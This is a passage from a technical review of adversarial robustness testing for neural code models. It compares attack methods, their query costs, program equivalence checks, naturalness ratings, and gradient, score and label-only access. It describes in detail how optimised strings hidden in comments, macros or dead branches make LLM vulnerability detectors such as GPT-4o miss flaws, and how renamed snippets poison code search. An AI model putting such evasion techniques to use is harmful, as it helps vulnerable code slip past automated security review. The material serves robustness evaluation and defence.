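Duan and colleagues report both counts. Each of Strike's calls produces ten rewrites of a block. Suppose that a call costs as much as 100 queries to CodeBERT:

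| Task | Queries | Proposal calls | Total cost in queries | Share due to proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 906 | 5.4 | 1,446 | 37% |
| Vulnerability detection | 1,505 | 3.7 | 1,875 | 20% |
| Summarisation | 155 | 4.2 | 575 | 73% |

The omission matters most when the query count is low. If AdvCodeGen uses all four steps and every rewrite parses the first time, it makes four calls to the proposing model and four queries to the target. The greedy search on `countAbove` needs up to 305 queries, about 76 times as many. But if each call counts as 100 queries, AdvCodeGen's total is 404, which is more than the greedy search needs. If a remote target limits queries, though, it is still worth using a model on the tester's own machine to propose edits.

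Duan and colleagues timed the whole process, so their running times include the time spent proposing edits. In the text experiments, a variant took an average of 4.71 seconds with a language model and 0.22 seconds with a fixed rule. At the success rates for words chosen by masking, finding one failure takes about 100 seconds with the language model and 13 seconds with deletion. However, human raters judged 74% of the language model's rewrites to be fluent and to keep the original label, compared with 19% of the deletions, so many of the failures found by deletion may not be valid.

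Rejected proposals cost money too. Dipongkor and colleagues needed about 3.2 GPT-4 calls for each usable variant. But GPT-4 wrote those variants without reference to any target model, so the researchers could use the same collection on all eight models. Strike's search depends on the target's scores, so a tester has to repeat it for each new model, although the initial dead-code proposals could be saved and reused.

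## Is the changed program still equivalent and natural?

Dipongkor and colleagues discarded more than two thirds of GPT-4's rewrites, mostly because LeetCode rejected them. A code model that changed its prediction on one of those programs might have been right. A changed prediction shows a fault only if the correct answer stayed the same, and some common transformations can change the correct answer with no obvious sign.

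### Edits that change the right answer

Renaming goes wrong when the new name already refers to something else. This Java class keeps track of a quota:

```java
class Quota {
    int total = 100;
    int remaining(int used) {
        int count = used + 1;
        return total - count;
    }
}
```

Renaming `count` to `total` turns the last line into `return total - total`. Both names now refer to the local variable, so the method always returns 0, but the code still compiles. A tester can avoid this by rejecting any name that already appears in the function. This check isn't enough in C, because a macro in another file may use a variable that doesn't appear in the function's text.

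Renaming a method can also break a program that uses reflection, which lets running code look up methods by name. Another file might find `countAbove` through the string "countAbove". Renaming the method doesn't change that string, so the program fails when the lookup runs.

Reordering statements that have side effects can change what a program does. Suppose `width = input.nextInt()` comes just before `height = input.nextInt()`. Neither line uses the other's variable, but swapping the lines gives each variable the other's value. Strike's static check, which looks for visible dependencies between variables, could miss this. A rewrite can also fix a flaw by accident. If it changes `i <= n` to `i < n` in a loop that overruns an array, a vulnerability detector that changes its prediction to "safe" is correct.

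Equivalence isn't always necessary. Asgari and colleagues describe tests by Bielik and Vechev that change integer constants in a program. The program then behaves differently, but a model that predicts variable types should still predict the same types.

Summaries are the hardest case, because names carry part of the meaning. *Evaluate-and-Purify* (Mu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that combines four bytes into a floating-point number. An attack renamed `float4` to `F256` and `d` to `j`, and the model's summary became "Calculate the F256 value of two bits". Its BLEU-4 score was zero, which treats both "F256" and "two bits" as the model's failures. "Two bits" is wrong, but "F256" comes straight from the new code, and a human reader might well have repeated it.

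### Four levels of evidence

| Evidence | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The program parses | Missing brackets, illegal names | Undefined variables, type errors |
| It compiles | Undefined variables, most type errors | Captured names, swapped inputs, broken reflection |
| It passes tests | Differences on the inputs the tests use | Differences on all other inputs |
| A proof shows equivalence | Every difference in the behaviour that the proof covers | Anything the proof leaves out, such as running time |

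In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) found that a published transformation introduced an error that a parser can't catch. It moved the declaration of `i` into the first of two loops, so the second loop used an undefined variable.

Many studies check only that the changed program parses, because their benchmarks store functions without the surrounding files. Compiling a function from FFmpeg requires the types, macros and other functions it uses, and running it also requires suitable inputs. Duan and colleagues therefore don't claim formal equivalence for Strike's programs. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) states the usual assumption that renaming an identifier everywhere keeps a program compilable, but an isolated function isn't enough to confirm this. *Code Transformation Rule Synthesis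 using LLMs* (2026) warns that an edit can preserve meaning within a method or class and still make the whole file invalid.

In *NatGVD* (2025), every file transformed from the Devign data compiled, and two of the researchers compared 100 of the new files with the originals by hand and found no change in behaviour. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* (2021) scores an attack by multiplying the relative drop in comment quality by the share of programs that compile. An attack that lowers quality by 60% and produces compilable code half the time scores 30%. This can still reward broken code. If the programs that don't compile caused the entire drop, the attack should score zero, not 30%. Measuring the drop only on programs that compile would avoid the problem.

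Tests are stronger evidence when they exist. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026) keeps a supposedly equivalent version of a buggy program only if it fails the same tests as the original. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) uses tests to judge repairs of more than 1,000 transformed bugs because checking so many repairs by hand wasn't feasible, but it acknowledges that passing the tests doesn't guarantee correctness.

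Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, measured how often tests miss changes in a program's behaviour. They asked six language models to simplify or speed up Python programs, then ran each original and its rewrite on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs. They counted the two as not equivalent if their results differed on any input. Of 3,538 rewrites that ran, 933 (26%) changed the program's behaviour, and 202 of those passed all the benchmark's tests. If all the equivalent rewrites also passed, about 7% of the rewrites that passed the tests were wrong.

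Having more tests didn't help much. The APPS benchmark has about 21 tests per problem and MBPP has three, yet both sets of tests missed about 22% of the faulty rewrites. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that many of the APPS tests exercise the same paths through the code. The generated inputs can miss differences too, so the true number of faulty rewrites may be higher.

No algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. A practical alternative is to prove once that a rewriting rule is safe under certain conditions, then check those conditions each time the rule is used. Hort and colleagues recommend a shared library of transformations with such proofs.

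### Rechecking published transformations

Hort and colleagues collected 94 transformations that 28 publications described as preserving behaviour. Only 19 of the publications shared their code. The researchers implemented 39 of the transformations, taken from four publications that supported C or C++ and offered several, and applied them to Devign functions. They inspected up to 20 results from each transformation by hand and found that 23 of the 39 changed the behaviour of at least one function.

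One bad result was enough to reject a transformation, so the 59% figure isn't the share of transformed programs that were wrong. Some of the transformation code also came from studies with different kinds of input. One renaming tool, for example, didn't handle functions that contained assembly code. But testers often reuse tools in this way, so the errors matter in practice. The check also didn't prove that the remaining 16 transformations were safe, since a transformation that breaks 14% of functions still has about a 5% chance of producing 20 correct results in a row.

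The 16 transformations that passed changed the predictions of two vulnerability detectors in 49% of cases. Broken transformations are therefore not the only reason the models appear weak, but they make it uncertain how weak the models are.

Concern about validity also helps explain why few studies change library calls or restructure functions. Asgari and colleagues note that changing a library call requires knowing how the library behaves, and that restructuring functions can alter variable scopes.

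### Can a language model check equivalence?

A tester without a test suite could ask a language model whether two programs are equivalent. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 4,500 pairs of short Python programs that differ by one to five edits. Half the pairs are equivalent, so guessing would score 50%. In the other half, exactly one edit changes the behaviour, for instance by swapping `+` and `-`.

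| Model | All pairs | One edit | Five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.2% | 99.2% | 97.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 94.7% | 98.9% | 91.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.9% | 78.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 55.5% | 58.0% | 53.7% |

The best models made almost no mistakes, but they needed to reason step by step. Without a worked example or an instruction to reason this way, Qwen3 scored 88.0% overall and 79.3% on pairs with five edits. GPT-4.1-nano labelled nearly all pairs as different and recognised only 11.6% of the equivalent ones, so using it as a filter would discard most valid test inputs.

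A tester who wants to repair a faulty transformation also needs to know which edit changed the program's behavior. Mistral identified that edit in 54.4% of the non-equivalent pairs, compared with 97.1% for GPT-OSS. Reconstructing the exact sequence of edits was much harder. GPT-OSS did best, at 39.3%, and no model exceeded 1.1% when there were five edits.

These results probably overstate how well a model would catch the errors that matter most to a tester. Saghatchian and colleagues confirmed each label with tests and kept a behaviour-changing edit only if it made at least one test fail. *SCRBench* therefore contains few, if any, subtle changes that pass every test. Its programs are also short introductory exercises, with none of the macros and missing definitions found in Devign.

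### How natural are the test inputs?

A changed program can be equivalent to the original and still look unlike anything a developer would write. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied this problem for models that fix bugs. They interviewed four senior developers and used the interviews to write specific criteria for naturalness. Three of the four were unsure what "natural" meant for a code change. Ten developers then applied the criteria to 1,098 transformed versions of real Java bugs, made with 18 kinds of edit, and judged 58.8% natural and 19.3% unnatural. One unnatural edit renamed `val1` to `b5saeqw1`.

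Natural edits produced 52.4% of the inputs that exposed a lack of robustness. Since they made up 58.8% of all edits, they appear to have caused failures about three quarters as often as other edits. Leaving out the other edits would lower the measured failure rate, but most of the failures would remain. Natural edits alone changed the outcome for 8.8% to 29.4% of bugs, depending on the repair tool, and some of these changes were improvements.

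For renaming attacks, the ratings conflict. Yang and colleagues' raters gave ALERT almost 4 out of 5, and Tian and colleagues' raters gave ALERT and CODA about 4.5 each and CARROT 2.94. But when Mu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate more than 50,000 successful attacks on the same five-point scale, ALERT averaged only 1.94.

Six programmers rated some of the attacks that GPT-4 rated, and their scores largely agreed with its scores. On ALERT's programs, the two matched exactly 49% of the time and were within one point 90% of the time. The gap between the studies may therefore come from the programs, the instructions or the choice of raters, rather than from GPT-4 scoring too harshly. A naturalness score from one study doesn't reliably predict the scores in another.

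Automatic measures only partly match human ratings of naturalness. Mu and colleagues found almost no correlation between human ratings and either CodeBLEU or perplexity, which measures how improbable the code is according to a language model. Embedding similarity had an average correlation of 0.44, and a model trained on GPT-4's ratings reached 0.68. The trained model gave 4% to 9% of unmodified programs a score of 2 or lower, and more than 60% a score of 4 or lower. Ordinary code often has poor names too, so requiring perfect naturalness would exclude many realistic programs.

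Le-Cong and colleagues tried comparing how predictable the code was to a language model before and after the edit. This measure ranked a natural edit above an unnatural one about 70% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

### Do unnatural inputs matter?

Le-Cong and colleagues argue that tests with unnatural inputs are weak evidence of how a model performs in ordinary use. A developer who makes a model robust to names like `b5saeqw1` may spend effort on a problem users never encounter. Unnatural inputs can also distort comparisons, since the relative robustness of the repair tools varied considerably depending on whether such edits were included.

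The opposing argument is that an attacker who wants to hide a flaw can use any name that compiles. Asgari and colleagues point out that a detector in an automated release process could miss a vulnerability after such a change and let the code be released. For a developer worried about this, the worst input matters more than the typical one, even if no honest programmer would write it.

The two sides are mostly asking about different risks. *GenCode* (2024) separates natural robustness, which concerns ordinary shifts in the data, from adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate attacks. The purpose of the test decides which constraints apply:

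| Purpose | What must stay the same | How natural the code must be |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate reliability in ordinary use | The program's behaviour | Close to what developers write |
| Test resistance to a malicious author | The flaw and the program's apparent function | Enough to get past reviewers and filters |
| Produce training examples | The correct label | No fixed requirement |

*Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) follows the first row. It tests a system that translates C into Rust. Because it studies real-world use rather than attacks, every edit has to be realistic as well as equivalent.

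A malicious author has more freedom to change the program's behaviour, since only the flaw has to keep working. But the code may still have to look natural if someone reviews it. Mu and colleagues trained a model to replace suspicious names with sensible ones, which restored the correct prediction for 98.8% of successful attacks on CodeBERT's clone detection. Those attacks weren't designed to evade this defence, so an author who knew about it might do better.

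A worst-case edit can still be natural. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes metrics from ReCode, a robustness benchmark for code generation, that measure the worst result over several random edits. Some of the edits only add blank lines or split a long line in two. A developer can therefore look for the most damaging edit among those that programmers might make.

### Why stronger searches need stricter checks

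A search can only try programs that its validity check accepts. Call this set $V(x)$, and let $T(x)$ again be the set of truly valid programs. If the check accepts every valid program and some broken ones too, then

$$\min_{x' \in V(x)} p(y \mid x') \;\le\; \min_{x' \in T(x)} p(y \mid x')$$

Broken programs give the search extra ways to succeed, and a program whose meaning has changed may be especially likely to change the model's prediction.

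Suppose no valid rewrite of a certain function changes a model's prediction, but one candidate in 1,000 is broken, passes the check anyway and does change it. Ten random tries have a 1% chance of finding such a candidate, while 2,000 tries have an 86% chance, so the longer search would usually report a weakness that doesn't exist. A search guided by the model's scores could find a broken candidate in fewer tries.

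The same pressure acts on naturalness. Du and colleagues found that attacks with higher success rates generally produced less natural code, and they suggest that odd names may work because they take the model outside its training data. Mu and colleagues' results for clone detection with CodeBERT show the pattern and an exception to it:

| Method | Success rate | GPT-4's naturalness score |
|---|---|---|
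| MHM | 36.6% | 1.13 |
| WIR-Random | 28.7% | 1.20 |
| BeamAttack | 17.5% | 1.86 |
| ALERT | 11.1% | 1.65 |

MHM and WIR-Random succeed most often but score lowest on naturalness. BeamAttack beats ALERT on both measures, so a better search can raise the success rate without making the names less natural.

You can't estimate how many successes are broken by inspecting a random sample of candidates, because the search doesn't select its successes at random. In the example above, 99.9% of candidates are valid and every success is false. The strictest check should therefore come after the search finds a program that changes the prediction. It then runs only once per apparent success, which makes compiling, fuzzing or human review more practical. If the program fails, the search can discard it and continue.

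## How much is access to gradients or scores worth?

The work needed to rank the 300 single renamings of `countAbove` depends on what the tester can see. A tester who sees only labels may be unable to rank them.

| Access | Forward passes | Backward passes | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 1 | 1 | An estimated effect for all 300 renamings |
| Scores | 300 | 0 | The exact effect of each renaming |
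| Labels | 300 | 0 | Which renamings change the answer, possibly none |

A backward pass takes roughly as much computing as two forward passes, so ranking with gradients takes about a hundredth of the computing. The gap grows with the number of candidates. With 50,000 names for each variable, the gradient still takes one forward and one backward pass, while scoring every name would take 250,000 queries.

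The saving is smaller for a whole search. A tester who renames all five variables one at a time, recomputing the gradient after each renaming, needs six forward passes and five backward passes, compared with up to 305 queries for the greedy search with scores. But the gradient gives only an estimate, so a careful tester would also run the ten top-ranked names in each round. That brings the total to 55 forward and five backward passes, equivalent to about 65 forward passes, or about a fifth of the greedy search's maximum.

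A more efficient search isn't necessarily more successful. Researchers often assume that white-box methods are stronger, but few have compared them with black-box methods on the same model. One obstacle was that DAMP, a white-box method, needs a one-hot vector for each name, while CodeBERT splits names into pieces. Yang and colleagues therefore considered DAMP inapplicable to CodeBERT. Wang and colleagues' code search attack later solved this problem by computing gradients for the pieces.

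### STRATA

One method without gradients, *STRATA* (Springer, Reinstadler and O'Reilly, 2021), did beat a gradient-based renaming attack. Springer and colleagues studied code2seq, which splits a variable name into tokens and adds up the embeddings of the first five. They noticed that tokens that are rare in the training data have short embedding vectors and frequent ones have long vectors, except that the most frequent tokens also have short vectors. They suggest that rare tokens appear too seldom for the model to learn much from them, while the most common tokens appear everywhere and so carry little information.

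A longer vector has more influence on the sum, and repeating a token makes the sum longer. If each token's vector has length $\ell$, five copies of one token add up to a vector of length $5\ell$, while five vectors pointing in unrelated directions add up to one of length $\sqrt{5}\,\ell$, or about $2.2\,\ell$. STRATA therefore renames a random local variable to something like `valueValueValueValueValue`. It never runs the target model during the search.

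The table shows code2seq's F1 score after this renaming, for a version trained on 16 million Java methods. The score was 0.608 before the attack.

| Tokens drawn from | One token | Five different tokens | One token five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole vocabulary | 0.536 | 0.547 | 0.488 |
| Those with the longest vectors | 0.542 | 0.396 | 0.360 |
| The most frequent | 0.548 | 0.427 | 0.388 |

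Choosing tokens by their frequency in the training data works nearly as well as choosing them by the length of their embedding vectors. A tester needs only the training data to count tokens, but needs the model's embedding table to measure the vectors.

Springer and colleagues compared STRATA with Ramakrishnan and colleagues' gradient-based attacks, using versions of code2seq trained on a smaller Java dataset. Gradient-based renaming left the model with 93.9% of its original F1 score, while STRATA's frequency version left it with 77.2%. Inserting a print statement with a gradient-chosen string left 75.3%, and choosing the most damaging transformation for each program left 59.4%. The version of STRATA that uses vector lengths left 74.4%, slightly less than the print statement, but it needs access to some of the model's weights.

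The comparison reflects the length of the names more than the value of gradients, because Ramakrishnan and colleagues' adversary fills each hole with a single token, whereas STRATA's name has five. When STRATA used a single frequent token on the smaller dataset, code2seq's F1 score rose slightly, from 0.369 to 0.372, whereas the gradient-chosen token had lowered it from 0.414 to 0.389. The two tests covered slightly different sets of methods, but using the gradient seems to have worked better when the names were of equal length. A tester could presumably do better than either method by using the gradient to choose which token to repeat.

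STRATA can also steer a prediction. When Springer and colleagues repeated a token from the frequent list five times, that token appeared in the predicted function name 35.6% of the time, compared with 3.9% for tokens from the whole vocabulary. Both this method and the word-frequency baseline that beat DAMP on four of ten target labels use associations that a tester can find by counting.

### Does the gradient do the work?

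CARROT uses gradients to guide the random renaming of MHM. *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), a literature review, says that the gradients reduce the computation and make the attack more efficient. However, CARROT also allows other kinds of edit, while MHM only renames identifiers, so its advantage over MHM can't be attributed to gradients alone.

CARROT isn't reliably better than a good search that uses scores, either. Tian and colleagues' results imply average success rates over five tasks of about 43% for CARROT and 38% for ALERT against CodeBERT. ALERT did better against GraphCodeBERT (about 47% to CARROT's 39%) and CodeT5 (about 41% to 34%). On clone detection, ALERT was ahead on all three models. If CARROT ran with its gradients, as its designers intended, the gradients didn't make up for whatever ALERT does better.

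*May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) found that, on language models, GCG did not clearly beat an unguided greedy search with the same starting point, number of steps and number of candidates. GCG scores every candidate it tries by running the model on it, so much of its progress may come from those scores. A tester without access to gradients can get the same scores, using one query per candidate.

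### Borrowing a surrogate's gradients

A tester without access to the target model's internals can search using a surrogate model's gradients, then run the target once on the result. The most compute-intensive part of the search runs on the tester's own machine, and the target only has to return a label.

Using a surrogate works to the extent that it and the target rely on the same clues. Models trained on similar code may learn the same associations between names and answers but still depend on different positions in the input. *A Small Leak Sinks All* (Li and Tang, 2025) found that the positions that matter most to one code model correlate surprisingly little with those that matter to another. A surrogate's importance ranking may therefore be a poor guide to which positions matter to the target, even if some of the edits found with the surrogate still work.

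Li and Tang's method, HABITAT, inserts six kinds of harmless text into Python programs, including comments, unused variables and loops that never run. It needs only the encoder of an older code model, the part that turns a program into a vector, and not a trained classifier. To find promising positions, it masks each one and measures how far the vector moves:

$$\text{importance}(p) = \lVert \text{Emb}(x) - \text{Emb}(x \oplus \text{mask}_p) \rVert_2$$

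At each position, a simple learning rule then chooses an edit, balancing those that have worked before against those rarely tried. The search used no feedback from large language models for code, but the resulting programs misled them up to 64% of the time.

Li and Tang credit Yefet and colleagues with finding edits that transfer between models that name code, but the DAMP success rates given earlier all come from edits found with the target's own gradients, so they don't show how common transfer is. Two studies from 2026 measured transfer on a much larger scale.

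### Transfer to closed vulnerability detectors

Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, tested six language models on 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions. They used GCG on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open model, to find strings that made it label vulnerable functions as safe. They optimised each string over ten functions at once, then inserted it unchanged into all the others. Each string could go in a variable name, a comment, an unused macro name, a disabled preprocessor block or a branch that never runs.

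These places limit which characters the string may contain, because a comment must not end early and a variable name must be legal. Sun and colleagues tried to compile 1,434 of the altered functions for each kind of edit. All compiled except for 9.1% of those edited by renaming, where the new name clashed with a symbol from a standard header. The main results count such failures as failed attacks. Apart from renaming, the edits only add text that can't affect what the program does.

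The table shows the share of each model's correctly detected flaws that it missed after the edit. GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini are closed OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025.

| Where the string went | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable name | 31.1% | 10.6% | 26.9% |
| Comment | 65.5% | 18.3% | 91.5% |
| Disabled preprocessor block | 71.6% | 28.1% | 98.8% |
| Unused macro name | 42.4% | 21.6% | 85.8% |
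| Branch that never runs | 19.1% | 17.6% | 63.2% |
| At least one of the five | 87.0% | 44.0% | 99.4% |

Attacks clearly transfer, but the rates depend heavily on the edit and the target. In the last row, the attacker gets five tries, and a developer can delete the three most effective places for attacks on GPT-4o before the model reads the code. Deleting comments and preprocessor directives reduced the success rate in those three places to zero but did not affect attacks in the other two.

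The detectors were also weak before any edits. GPT-4o found only 46% of the flaws and raised false alarms on 36% of safe functions. GPT-5-mini found 74% but raised false alarms on 54%, so part of its resistance to the edits could come from a tendency to call everything vulnerable. But that tendency alone isn't much protection. CodeAstra, an open detector, raised false alarms on 70% of safe functions, yet for 95% of the flaws it had originally found, at least one of the five edits made it miss the flaw.

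In comments, the optimised string succeeded 91.5% of the time, compared with 13.2% for random tokens of the same length. The random tokens were inserted without any search, so this gap measures the value of searching, with or without gradients. In renaming, the transferred name did worse than random names. It succeeded on only 4.7% of functions with CodeAstra and 1.3% with StarCoder2-15B, while random names succeeded on 7% to 30%, depending on the model.

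### The target's own gradients

Sun and colleagues also repeated the optimisation directly on some of the open targets. These are some of the results:

| Target | Edit | String from surrogate | String from target's own gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Variable name | 26.9% | 92.6% |
| CodeAstra | Variable name | 4.7% | 85.4% |
| CodeAstra | Disabled block | 42.6% | 16.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Variable name | 34.7% | 43.5% |
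| Llama-3.1-8B | Comment | 64.5% | 42.0% |
| StarCoder2-15B | Comment | 4.0% | 69.6% |

For renaming, access to the target's own gradients can help a great deal. The surrogate's size also matters. Against Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, names from surrogates with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters succeeded less than 7% of the time, compared with 26.9% for names from the 14-billion-parameter surrogate. But a better surrogate doesn't always help much. Names optimised on the 32-billion-parameter model raised the success rate against GPT-5-mini only from 10.6% to 13.4%.

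Sun and colleagues tried all five edits on CodeAstra, Llama and StarCoder2, for 15 comparisons. The target's own gradients did better than the surrogate's in nine, worse in five and equally well in one. More access can't weaken the best available attack, because a tester with gradients can also try the surrogate's string. In the five worse cases, then, GCG missed a better string that existed. In a separate run on the surrogate, the loss fell steadily when GCG optimised a variable name but stopped improving early when it optimised a comment.

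Small differences in this table mean little. When the researchers repeated the renaming attack with different sets of ten functions, the success rates had standard deviations of 7 to 11 percentage points. Llama's nine-point gain on renaming could therefore be due to chance, but CodeAstra's 81-point gain is too large to be explained that way.

Using white-box access takes substantial compute on a model as large as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, where the renaming attack took about 20 hours on one H100 GPU. The attack tested 256 candidates in each of 500 steps on up to ten functions, so it measured as many as 1.28 million altered programs but computed only about 5,000 gradients. The measurements come to roughly 1,140 for each of the 1,121 flaws the model originally detected, which is similar to the number ALERT often uses on a single program. Unlike ALERT, this attack produces a string that also works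 on functions not used in the search.

### Transfer in code search

Renamings transfer much better in code search. Wang and colleagues used CodeT5+ to rename identifiers in 10,000 irrelevant Python snippets so that each would match a particular query. This raised the similarity score on CodeT5+ itself by an average of 38.9 points out of 100. On Voyage-code-3, a closed model, the same snippets gained 27.1 points, and 98.96% of them moved closer to the query. In C++, the gain on Voyage-code-3 was 14.0 points.

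The size of the gain on the surrogate also helps predict the gain on the target. In Python, gains on Voyage-code-3 had a correlation of 0.64 with gains on CodeT5+ and 0.88 with gains on OASIS. A tester can therefore use the surrogate to discard weak candidates before sending anything to a paid service.

In a separate code search test on 1,000 pairs of queries and snippets, white-box access to a different model helped far more than black-box access to the target, Voyage-code-3. Wang and colleagues compared transferring snippets from that model with running an adapted version of CodeAttack directly against the target. CodeAttack made about 10.8 million calls and raised similarity by 5.2 points, while the transferred snippets needed one call each and raised it by 28.0 points.

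The effect on search results depends on how many altered snippets the attacker can add. When Wang and colleagues altered 10% of the irrelevant snippets for each query, Voyage-code-3's mean reciprocal rank fell from 87.1 to 9.5 on a 100-point scale. In a more realistic test, 20 queries shared a collection of 500 snippets, with one altered snippet aimed at each query. The score fell by 11.9 points for OASIS and 14.4 for Nomic-embed-code, and the correct snippet usually stayed in the top five.

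Wang and colleagues also asked two large language models to pick the function that matched a description, after replacing two of the wrong candidates with altered ones. The table shows the average drop in accuracy across five programming languages with each part of the method removed in turn. The style rule keeps naming conventions such as underscores and capital letters.

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
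|---|---|---|
| Full method | 17.6 points | 17.0 points |
| Without the gradient | 10.8 points | 11.0 points |
| Without similarity to the query | 6.2 points | 8.4 points |
| Without the style rule | 4.2 points | 3.6 points |

The version without gradients kept more than 60% of the effect. The style rule made almost no difference on the embedding models, but it mattered most here, perhaps because a language model gives odd names less weight.

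Test inputs may transfer unusually easily between code search models. Any search model has to connect the words in a query with the words in the code, so a name that resembles the query looks relevant to all of them. Vulnerability detectors have no such obvious clue, and the names that mislead one detector may depend on quirks of its training. That would explain why Sun and colleagues' renamings transferred so unevenly.

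### When only the label is visible

*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, points out that a tester who sees only labels can't estimate a gradient by comparing outputs, because small changes to the input usually don't change the label.

The usual solution is to search backwards. In *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020), which attacks text classifiers, the search begins with a heavily altered text that the model already gets wrong. It then brings the text closer to the original while keeping the prediction wrong. The tester no longer needs a score from the model, because the quantity to minimise is the size of the edit, $d$:

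$$\min_{x' \in T(x)} d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad M(x') \neq y$$

On `countAbove`, the tester would rename all five variables at random until the label changed, then restore the original names one by one. If the label stays wrong after restoring `limit`, that renaming wasn't needed. If restoring `count` brings back the correct label, the tester puts the new name back. Trying each original name once takes five queries, but finding a renaming that changes the label can take far more. If 30% of random renamings change it, the search takes about three tries on average, but if only one in 10,000 does, it takes about 10,000.

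The evidence for label-only search on code models is thin. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* cites 13 works on attacks that use scores and only one on an attack that uses only labels, DIP. DIP uses another model to guide how it inserts dead code and repeats until the label changes. In their recent work on Strike, Duan and colleagues still assume access to scores for classification.

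The few available results suggest that losing access to scores need not greatly weaken an attack. DIP, which uses only labels, did about as well as the score-based ALERT in the HogVul experiments, and AdvCodeGen, which also uses only labels, beat ALERT against most of its targets. But the three methods make different kinds of edit, so neither comparison isolates the value of scores. A proper test would run the same search over the same edits twice, once with scores and once with only labels.

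### Developers and outside evaluators

A developer testing its own model has the weights, so it can compute gradients and run as many queries as its hardware allows. An outside evaluator of a closed model usually can't, and may see only labels. The two can therefore get very different results for the same model. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B kept 73% of its correct detections when variables were renamed using the surrogate, but about 7% when the renaming used its own gradients.

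Which figure matters depends on whether an attacker can get the model's weights. If the weights are public, as they are for this model, an attacker can compute the gradients too, so the lower figure applies. If they are secret, the higher figure is closer to what an outsider could achieve with that surrogate, though a better surrogate might do more damage. A developer relying on secrecy should still try strings from other models, since these beat strings found with the target's own gradients in a third of Sun and colleagues' comparisons. When an outside evaluator finds an input that the model gets wrong, the result is as informative as it would be with full access, because the error doesn't depend on how the input was found. Failing to find such an input is much weaker evidence, and scores from the developer would help show whether the model was close to a mistake.

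## Which methods succeed most often, and at what cost?

A method's measured success rate depends partly on who runs the experiment. Against CodeBERT detectors fine-tuned on Devign, ALERT succeeded on 53.6% of functions in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, who designed it, and on 52.3% when Zhang and colleagues compared it with RNNS. Štorek and colleagues measured 62.4% for ALERT, and *HogVul* gives 78.4%. Because these figures differ by up to 26 points, methods can be ranked only from studies that ran several of them on the same models and data, and there are only a few such studies.

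### Five methods on nine targets

Du and colleagues made the earlier systematic comparison in 2023. They attacked CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART on clone detection, vulnerability detection and summarisation, using more than 100 million queries. They ran MHM, WIR-Random, ALERT, StyleTransfer and ACCENT. ACCENT was originally designed to attack summarisation models, and it picks new names whose vectors are close to the original's. The rates below are averages over the three models.

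| Method | Clones | Vulnerabilities | Summaries | All tasks | Queries | Minutes | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 45.6% | 37.3% | 90.6% | 57.8% | 1,614 | 4.4 | 2,800 |
| WIR-Random | 33.6% | 17.8% | 64.9% | 38.8% | 213 | 0.5 | 550 |
| ACCENT | 32.3% | 30.4% | 46.6% | 36.4% | 160 | 2.8 | 440 |
| ALERT | 10.1% | 8.8% | 42.2% | 20.3% | 1,946 | 4.3 | 9,600 |
| StyleTransfer | 0.5% | 18.9% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 446 | 14.7 | 3,700 |

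The last column divides the average number of queries by the average success rate, which gives the approximate number of queries per success, including those spent on failed attempts.

No single method was best on all three of success rate, efficiency and naturalness. MHM had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations of model and task, and ACCENT had the highest in the other two. ACCENT used the fewest queries, and WIR-Random took the least time. ALERT's modified programs were closest to the originals on three of four measures, and ACCENT's were closest on the fourth, the share of tokens changed. MHM and WIR-Random made the largest changes.

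ALERT used the most queries and had the second-lowest success rate, which doesn't fit the trade-off Du and colleagues describe, in which higher success requires more queries. WIR-Random succeeded almost twice as often as ALERT with about a ninth of the queries. ALERT's restriction to natural names makes more of its searches fail, and each failed greedy search leads to a long genetic search, which adds queries.

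Mu and colleagues, who designed none of these attacks, measured the methods' success rates for clone detection with CodeBERT. The methods ranked in the same order as in Du and colleagues' results, but each success rate was roughly a fifth lower.

### Strike and four rivals

Duan and colleagues compared Strike with four other methods on CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5. These are the average success rates:

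| Method | Clones | Vulnerabilities | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 35.50% | 98.54% | 73.51% |
| CODA | 24.55% | 93.32% | not run |
| ITGen | 20.65% | not run | not run |
| ALERT | 17.85% | 63.10% | 48.44% |
| BeamAttack | 14.16% | not run | 37.26% |

(The paper prints 61.10% as ALERT's average for vulnerability detection, but its three rates there, 50.49%, 62.46% and 76.36%, average 63.10%.)

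Strike's lead over the best rival was statistically significant in all nine combinations. The ranking by number of queries and running time varied by task. On clone detection, ITGen and CODA used the least of both, Strike came next, and BeamAttack and ALERT used the most. On vulnerability detection, CODA used the most and ALERT the least. On summarisation, Strike used the least. With CodeBERT as the target, Strike's average running times on the three tasks were 0.35, 0.33 and 0.14, probably in minutes, which would be 8 to 21 seconds per program.

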